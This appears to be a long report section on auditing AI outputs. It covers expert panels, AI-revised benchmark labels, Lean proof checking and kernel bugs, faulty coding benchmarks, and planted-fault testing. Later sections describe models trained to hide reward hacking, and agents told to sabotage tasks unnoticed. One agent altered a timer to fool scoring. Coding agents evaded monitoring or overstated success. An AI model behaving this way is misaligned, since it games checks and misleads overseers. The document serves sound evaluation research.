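Disagreement among panel members seems to be noise on some items and a real difference of opinion on others, and an organiser can often find out which by asking again. The members would get any missing facts, reread the item and vote separately a second time. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably noise. If it persists, it may help to divide the question. For example, a panel of psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, and leave it to whoever sets the audit's policy to decide whether it has to.

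The organiser should keep the individual votes as well as the majority verdict, because the votes can't be recovered from the verdict. Two votes per item are too few to show how opinion is divided. If 90% of physicians would accept an answer, two chosen at random will disagree about it 18% of the time. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two graders.

### Letting AI correct the panel

Some answers are too hard for experts to check unaided in the time available. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among these, including 120 into which they had inserted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the inserted errors.

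Huang and colleagues propose a method called audit-then-score. An AI agent checks claims that already have labels, and wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence. An expert compares this evidence with the reasoning behind the label and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers score the agent against the labels only after this review. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the labels' accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. For comparison, marking every test claim as unsupported would have been 84% accurate.

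AI-proposed revisions do bring some of the dependence back. Huang and colleagues report how the experts' verdicts changed after they saw an agent's, and their percentages convert to these counts for the first round:

| Experts' labels on the 143 test claims | Before the agent's proposals | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 87 | 115 |
| Wrong, where the agent was right | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong, where the agent was wrong too | 16 | 20 |

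The number of wrong labels halved, from 56 to 28. But the agent was also wrong on 20 of those 28 (71%), compared with 16 of the original 56 (29%). The agent led the experts to correct 32 labels and to change 4 correct labels to wrong ones. The experts corrected none of the 16 mistakes they already shared with the agent, as one would expect from a method that reviews only disagreements.

The agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. It would have scored 56% against the original labels, because it would have lost credit for the 40 claims on which it was right and the experts were wrong. It would have scored 81% against the revised labels, because they include 20 of its mistakes. (These figures treat each verdict as either supported or unsupported, as Huang and colleagues do when they score AI checkers.) The revised labels are much better for testing an unrelated system, but they overstate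 the accuracy of the agent that helped revise them, and probably of any system that makes similar mistakes.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, proposed the revisions in two of the three rounds and later scored highest on the finished benchmark. Its role in the revisions may explain some of its lead, but probably not all of it, because it also did well on outside datasets that it had not helped to label.

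Huang and colleagues recognise that revisions can gradually fit a benchmark to the agents that propose them. They plan to let AI agents judge most future disputes, but to have experts re-audit the benchmark once more than 5% of its verdicts have changed. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the labels that no agent has disputed, because shared mistakes remain there. Organisers could keep some labels that no AI system has influenced and use them to test the agents that proposed revisions.

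### Judging one alleged error at a time

Another approach is to give the panel a smaller question. A mathematician may not have time to verify a 50-page proof, but can often check whether a particular step fails. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with an evaluation that counts an answer as correct if no other model has pointed out an error in it that stands up to checking.

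One model writes a question and answers it. If any other model finds an error in that answer, or shows that the question is badly posed, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise a second model answers it. The first model must either accept the second model's answer or identify a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a missing step. Other models then vote on whether the fault is real. Human judges decide only when the vote is not unanimous. They see only the alleged fault, the evidence for it and the two models' arguments.

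If a judge confirms a real error, the answer is wrong, no matter who found the error. An answer that survives criticism has weaker support, because the critic may have missed a problem. If both models learned the same false theorem, the critic will accept the answer and no human will see it. Human judges also never see a false objection that the AI judges unanimously uphold, and Kohli's panel of nine models showed that unanimous AI judges can be wrong.

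Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable and matched other measures of ability well, even when weaker models replaced the human judges. These results are encouraging for ranking models, but they don't show that individual verdicts were right, since errors shared by all the models would leave the rankings just as stable. Sending the human judges a random sample of the accepted answers and unanimous verdicts would help estimate how many are wrong, at least where the judges can check the whole answer.

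The method also works only when someone can point to a specific error. A counterexample can disprove a mathematical claim, but there is no equivalent for a research proposal that is merely unimportant, or for a reply to a distressed user that one psychiatrist finds too cold.

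## Formal specifications and automatic checkers

When an auditor can write a formal specification of a correct output, an ordinary program called a checker can test outputs against it. The checker gives the same verdict every time. Because it isn't trained on web data, it doesn't pick up misconceptions from that data as the audited system can, but the person or model that wrote the specification may share some of them.

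### Four kinds of checker

The main kinds of checker, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | An answer and the expected text | Match or no match | The answer key, and that no correct answer looks different |
| Unit tests | A program, sample inputs and expected results | Pass or fail on each sample | The expected results, and that the samples cover what matters |
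| Model checker | A simplified description of a system, and a rule | No violation, or a list of steps that breaks the rule | The rule, the checker, and that the description fits the real system |
| Proof assistant | A statement and a proof | Proof accepted or rejected | The statement, its definitions and the program that checks proofs |

An exact-match rule compares text. If the key to a maths question is "3.5", the rule fails "7/2", which is equally correct.

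Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs. If a leap-year program is tested only on 2023 and 2024, a version that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass both tests and still get 1900 wrong.

A model checker examines every state a system can reach. Say an AI agent handles refunds, and the company must never pay an amount that a manager didn't approve. The agent can request £40 or £4,000, change the amount, and pay once the manager has approved either amount. Two amounts, three approvals (none, £40 or £4,000) and two payment statuses (paid or unpaid) make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible states. The model checker starts from the agent's request, follows every permitted step and tests the rule in each state it reaches. It would find that the agent can request £40, get approval, change the amount to £4,000 and pay. A tester might never have tried that order. If the designers make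 every change of amount cancel the approval, no reachable state breaks the rule.

Adding thirty yes-or-no details to a description of software would multiply the number of states by about a billion, so engineers usually check a simplified one. If they leave out a second payment route that exists in the real software, the model checker can't find violations that use that route.

A proof assistant can cover infinitely many cases because it checks an argument instead of trying each case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

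### A sorting program that returns nothing

Even the strongest checker is no help if the specification is incomplete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output is in order:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j

If a specification requires only that a program return a list with no two items in the wrong order, a program that returns the empty list for every input, including [3, 1, 3], satisfies it. Lean would accept a very short proof that this program always meets the specification.

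The missing clause has to say that the program keeps the items it received. Requiring the output to have the same length isn't enough, because [0, 0, 0] would pass. If every input value must also appear in the output, [1, 1, 3] still passes. The clause that works counts each value v:

count(v, output) = count(v, input)

The empty list now fails because the input contains two 3s and the empty list contains none. Only [1, 3, 3] satisfies both clauses. Every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, so a program proved to meet the specification for all inputs sorts correctly, no matter who wrote it. It might still be too slow to use, since the specification sets no time limit.

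### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Real tests have gaps like this too, and some also require things nobody asked for. AI developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, to compare coding models. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

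OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious faults that the earlier review had missed in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

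The 138 problems were ones a model had struggled with, so the rate for the full set of 500 is probably lower than 59.4%. It is still at least 16%, because 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems.

These faults make good code fail, and they also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included accurate information about when the software had introduced it. Human programmers wrote the tests, but the software is public, so a model's training data can include details that the description leaves out.

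OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of them are sound, broken tasks account for at least ten points of that score.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. Such tests matter most to an auditor because they let errors through, whereas an overly strict test produces a failure that someone may investigate.

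Code can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some rejections were about style, but others were for fixes that didn't work or that broke other code. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer agents may do better.

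### What a proof checker depends on

Lean checks proofs without relying on training data. Every proof must pass through its kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component and which tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If an AI system and its auditing model both learned the same false theorem from the web, the kernel will still reject a proof that relies on it, because nobody can supply a valid proof of that theorem.

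This assumes that the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, it exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Checkers can therefore share errors through copying, as web pages do.

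Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that a false proof needed two different bugs to get through, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. An accidental error is unlikely to trigger a bug in both checkers, but a capable AI system could look for two bugs and combine them. Kumar cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

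Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being told to, but a model can exploit one unintentionally. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug outside the kernel. The bug let a command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way.

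Lean now includes con-leche, a kernel with its own correctness proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Users therefore don't have to trust Claude's judgement, but they do have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes and the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version in Rust reduces the risk of a bug in that software going unnoticed, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

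### Translating a statement into Lean

People usually write theorems in words and symbols, and someone has to translate them into Lean. The kernel can't tell whether the translation means the same as the original. A post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

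Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.

A model that translates statements into a formal specification can introduce its own misreadings. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198. Two judge models accepted 131 of these translations as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the other 67 had changed the meaning, so at least 27% of the valid translations were wrong.

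One of the 54 concerned sets of matrices. The textbook states that a nonempty set closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but lacks the identity. The textbook's author had left readers to assume that every matrix in the set had an inverse.

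Letting the agent see Lean's error messages led to more accepted translations, but also to many more that were valid Lean and still rejected. In the simplest comparison, valid translations rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number accepted rose from 45 to 127, and the number rejected rose from 9 to 76. The error messages helped the agent write valid Lean but didn't show whether a translation had kept the original meaning.

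Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 54 valid translations it rejected, a further review found real errors in only 4. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. But Opus 5.5 did part of that review, including the review of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

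Research mathematics is harder to translate, even for experts. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for faults. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, and the mathematicians confirmed and fixed these mistakes. In 7 other cases, the published theorem lacked a necessary assumption.

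Auditing models are well suited to checking formal translations of theorems, because their objections are often easy to verify. A model that flags a statement as wrong can offer a counterexample for Lean to check. If the model finds no error, it gives Lean nothing comparable to check, and it may have misread the theorem in the same way as the translator. *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks and papers, therefore uses models to sort statements for review but relies on a human expert to approve them.

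Ordinary programs can also find some faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of them on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Many came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0. In 398 cases the programs found a fault that a machine can certify, such as a "theorem" that is false for certain numbers, or assumptions that contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can "solve" such a problem without doing the intended mathematics. The counts include some duplicates because the versions overlap.

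### Who checked what in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

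A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the theorem's statement, which was part of Mathlib, so its meaning was settled. Programs did nearly everything else, and no step required anyone to follow the argument. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several kernels, including con-leche, checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers and got the same file.

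A successful proof also provides some evidence that the statement was formalized correctly. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the Riemann hypothesis excludes. If Mathlib's statement had not excluded these points, it would have been false and no valid proof could exist. A statement that is too weak is a bigger danger, because it may still be provable. If Mathlib's statement had covered only the zeros up to some fixed height, a long calculation could have proved it without settling the hypothesis. The sorting specification was also too weak, since an easier task satisfied it.

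Checking the statement takes much more work when AI also wrote the definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false. But it doesn't rule out a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

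Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the Lean statement accurately expresses the written theorem, the theorem is true even if the two proofs differ, but the Lean proof then doesn't show that the written argument is sound. An auditor judging the written argument would need to compare the two proofs step by step.

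Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often models will mistranslate ordinary theorems.

### What can be specified

Arithmetic is easy to specify, since a program can recompute every total in a report. Access rules, such as who may issue refunds, are also easy to specify once someone has listed who may do what. Type safety means that a program never confuses kinds of data, for instance by adding a date to a price, and many programming languages check it automatically. In all three cases, people already agree on what the rule means.

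Helpfulness is much harder to specify. A reply to a grieving person can be accurate, polite and brief and still be no help. Honesty can be specified in part. For example, a checker can compare an agent's claim that all the tests passed with the test log, but the agent might have deleted the failing tests first. Someone who thinks of that can add a rule against it, but whether an omission misleads a reader generally depends on what that reader already knows and needs to decide.

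Some questions used to be impractical to settle only because formal proof took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In 2026, Anthropic generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proofs about ordinary software are also becoming easier to produce. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how AI systems helped prove that cryptographic code already in production was correct, using existing libraries of mathematical definitions as the specification.

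In another case, which de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, an AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under about a gigabyte. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it has a gap like the one in the sorting specification, because two programs that copied the file unchanged would also satisfy it. An auditor would need another clause, or the tests, to establish that the files get smaller.

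AI systems now write specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow that studied three codebases, wrote its own specifications and proved over 1,200 theorems. The workflow found real bugs in a drone autopilot, and those bugs matter regardless of who wrote the specifications. The theorems are weaker evidence that the rest of the code is right, because a model that gets a function's purpose wrong can write the same error into the specification and then prove that the code meets that specification.

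Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply missing definitions. Browning and colleagues translated only 50 of the 207 papers they considered, and Mathlib lacks the definitions needed even to state theorems in several fields. Mathematicians and AI systems can add those definitions over time because mathematicians mostly agree on what the terms mean. The psychiatrists who disagreed about AI disclaimers had no shared standard to formalize.

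## Faults planted on purpose

A tester who plants a fault in an output knows it is there without needing an expert panel or a formal specification. The tester can then measure the auditing model's true positive rate on the altered outputs and its false positive rate on unaltered ones, provided the unaltered outputs are sound.

The idea of planting faults on purpose is older than language models. Operators of SAGE, an American air defence system, spent hours watching radar screens for aircraft that hardly ever came, so the system added artificial aircraft to keep the operators alert and measure their performance. In the 1970s, software engineers borrowed the idea and began hiding bugs in programs to test the people looking for bugs.

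### Estimating how many real faults remain

The engineers also used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones were left, a method called error seeding. Suppose a tester plants 50 faults in a program and an auditing model finds 40 of them. The model also flags 24 faults that nobody planted, and a programmer confirms that they are real. If the model finds the same share of real faults as of planted ones, the total number of real faults, N, satisfies

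24 / N = 40 / 50

so N = 24 × 50/40 = 30. About six real faults are still in the program.

This assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If the model finds 80% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, the same 24 discoveries imply 60 real faults, with 36 still undiscovered. The difference can't be detected from the counts. The assumption was roughly correct in early software research, but errors of the same type varied a lot in how hard they were to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

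The tester already has labels for the 50 planted faults, but the programmer still has to check every other flag.

### Models trained to misbehave

Testers can also plant a fault in an AI system itself, by training it to misbehave. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking and conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Such a test is hard to repeat, because people who have learned what the planted fault is can't take part again.

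In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

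The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

The planting method affected the investigator's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a detection rate for planted faults depends on how they were planted as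 well as on the auditor.

The scoring also favours the investigator, which can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. But it is too harsh in another respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults that Llama already had, and an investigator that correctly reported one got no credit.

Training doesn't always instil the intended fault reliably. *AuditBench* includes a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the original Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original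 Llama, but that is a weaker test. If an investigator found the behaviour in only the 7 models that passed, a tester who assumed training had worked on all 13 would score it at 54%, even though it had found every fault that reliably appeared.

### Agents told to sabotage their work

METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to test auditing models on logs. It contains natural and planted misbehaviour. METR found the 103 natural examples of reward hacking by searching existing runs for suspicious scores and keywords, then having people review them. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught.

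Claude often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have let auditing models identify the planted transcripts. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the natural transcripts through the same editing so that auditing models couldn't use signs of editing to tell the two kinds apart.

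At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditing models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, but they missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real running time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

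Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with two models from METR's study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They reported a near-perfect catch rate for reward hacking. This may not reflect progress in the models, because OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* attributes a 98% catch rate to GPT-5, which was also METR's best auditing model. Hall and Thompson may have scored different transcripts from METR's.

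The best catch rate for sandbagging was about the same as METR's a year earlier. One possible reason is that the transcripts don't contain enough evidence, since a deliberately wrong answer can look just like a mistake. METR found that hiding the agents' reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

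Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested 12 AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Language models planted the 357 errors that the benchmark counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the machine learning papers, and a program checked each edit.

The planted errors cover citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems, at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered copies with at most four errors each.

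Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% in either field, so training a model as a reviewer evidently doesn't ensure that its approval is informative.

Consulting an outside reference helped find citation errors in astrophysics but gave no clear advantage in machine learning. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3%, while the best systems found 58% to 60% without reading the cited papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine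 learning literature better, so their stored knowledge was often enough.

The researchers also counted false alarms on the unaltered copies. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and only three flags (2.8%) were judged clearly false in the checks. Some of the others were real problems in the original papers, and some were too ambiguous to settle. The 2.8% is a share of flags, so it isn't comparable with METR's 5%, which is a share of sound transcripts.

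AI judges decided whether each review had found the planted errors, and a human checked these decisions for only one paper. The limited checking is less of a concern because the judges knew what each error was and only had to see whether the review mentioned it. When a reviewer flagged something that wasn't a planted error, deciding whether the flag was false was harder, and the judges could make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

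### How many flags are real

Testers choose how many faults to plant, and they usually plant far more than an auditor would meet in practice. This doesn't change the true and false positive rates, but it does change precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault. If a share p of items has a fault, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the earlier example, an auditing model caught 80% of faults and flagged 5% of sound items, and only about one flag in seven was real when 1% of items had a fault. The same model looks very different at other fault rates:

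| Share of items with a fault | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 62% | 96% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The first row uses the rate among the MALT transcripts that people reviewed (1,676 of 2,690). The 2% row is closer to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%, though some sessions may have had both. Across those sessions, the auditing model in the table would correctly flag about 138 and raise about 421 false alarms for each behaviour.

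METR chose the 5% limit because that was roughly how many false alarms its staff could review during an evaluation. For half of all flags to be correct when 1% of items have a fault, the auditing model would have to flag only 0.8% of sound items while still catching 80% of faults. Making it flag fewer items would reduce false alarms but also make it miss more faults. Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off, with false alarms rising as they tried to catch every real problem.

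A team that only wants to know how common faults are can correct for the false alarms. If the model flags a share f of all items, the estimated share with a fault is

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With f = 5.75%, this gives 0.75/75, or 1%. But when faults are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate is 4%, the estimate from the same flags rises to 2.3%. The unaltered items used to measure the false positive rate therefore need as much care as the planted faults.

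### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

METR warns that its prompted examples of sandbagging are often obvious and that real cases could be much subtler. Faults planted by training can also leave traces in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits, including false beliefs and secret words. An AI agent that could compare a model's internal activity before and after the training identified what the training was about better than agents that could only question the model. An auditor looking for a fault that arose in ordinary training would rarely have a copy of the model that differed only in that fault.

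These findings suggest that detection rates for planted faults are too optimistic, but planting can also make a fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain a decision, which left an auditor with less evidence. In a second collection of 19 models, one method of reading a model's internal activity recovered the planted quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

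Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and had an AI investigator examine 163 of the models. Models that had kept more of their chat ability revealed less about the gender bias in their internal activity, while those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the race bias. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the fault, so a tester can't correct for it by lowering every detection rate by a fixed amount.

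The models also mentioned some biases more often than others when reasoning aloud, and how often they mentioned a bias correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the investigator found it by questioning alone. A fault that a model openly uses in its reasoning is therefore a poor stand-in for one it never mentions.

A direct measurement would compare planted and natural examples of the same fault. MALT comes close, but its natural examples are mostly reward hacking and its planted ones are sandbagging, so the 87% and 78% detection rates don't measure the gap. METR tried telling models to reward hack, which would have allowed the comparison, but this didn't work very well. The natural examples are also a biased sample, because they include only misbehaviour that METR's searches found. An auditing model might do much worse on cases those searches missed.

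Until someone makes that comparison, the most useful precaution is to plant faults in several ways and report the detection rate for each. If the rates are similar, the result is less likely to depend on how the tester planted the faults. In *AuditBench*, they ranged from 22% to 51%, so reporting only an average would hide the most important finding, that detection varied with the planting method.

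### When a similar model plants the faults

An auditing model might share blind spots with the model that planted the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because Claude planted the errors in one field and Gemini in the other. These are the detection rates when each reviewer had detailed instructions:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, errors planted by Claude | Machine learning, errors planted by Gemini |
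|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 51.1% |

If models tended to miss errors planted by their own family, Claude's lead over Gemini should be larger in machine learning than in the other field. It is larger, at 21.1 points compared with 16.0, but the five-point difference is well within the margin of error. The two fields also differ in other ways, so this is very weak evidence of a family effect.

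Such a comparison would not reveal a more serious problem, which is that a model can deliberately plant only errors it can identify as errors. If it learned from the shared corpus that lightning never strikes the same place twice, it won't plant that claim as a mistake. It might even plant the correct statement as an error and mark down any auditing model that accepts it. Faults planted by a model therefore tend to leave out the misconceptions it shares with the auditor.

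The remedy is to take some of the planted faults from an outside reference. A pharmacist could compare old dosing guidelines with current ones, pick outdated doses that many web pages still give, and insert them into otherwise correct medical answers. The auditing model's detection rate on those answers would measure the blind spot directly. This takes more work than asking a model for errors, but the pharmacist can check each dose once and plant it in many answers.

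### Faults that look like tests

An auditing model may also identify a fault as planted and search more thoroughly than it would in normal work. A test transcript might mention a well-known benchmark, or contain several glaring errors where real transcripts have none. The model's detection rate would then measure how well it performs when it has detected a test.

The experiments above reduced some of these clues. Zubeldia and colleagues spread each paper's errors over three copies so that no copy had implausibly many, and METR edited the natural transcripts in the same way as the planted ones. A tester altering documents could also make harmless edits to the sound copies, so that an auditing model that only detected edits would raise false alarms.

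A team that already uses an auditing model could follow SAGE's example and occasionally plant faults in its ordinary work. The planted faults would have to be about as rare as real ones, and someone would have to remove them before anybody acted on the results. At one planted fault per thousand transcripts, the team would need to process 50,000 transcripts to get 50, so this suits a company that audits agents every day better than a researcher with six days to investigate one incident.

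## Getting the auditing model to follow the reference

An independent reference improves an audit only if the auditing model receives it and follows it, even when it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. A typical prompt for an LLM judge fails the first condition because it contains just a question and an answer, without the documents that the answer came from. The second condition is harder to check because, wherever the reference and the model's stored knowledge agree, a model that ignores the reference gives the same verdicts as one that follows it.

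### Judging with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same auditing models the same outputs with and without the source material. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The audited system retrieved three passages and said they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because this answer looks like sensible caution, an auditing model that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The same model flagged the answer when it was also shown the passages, because one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

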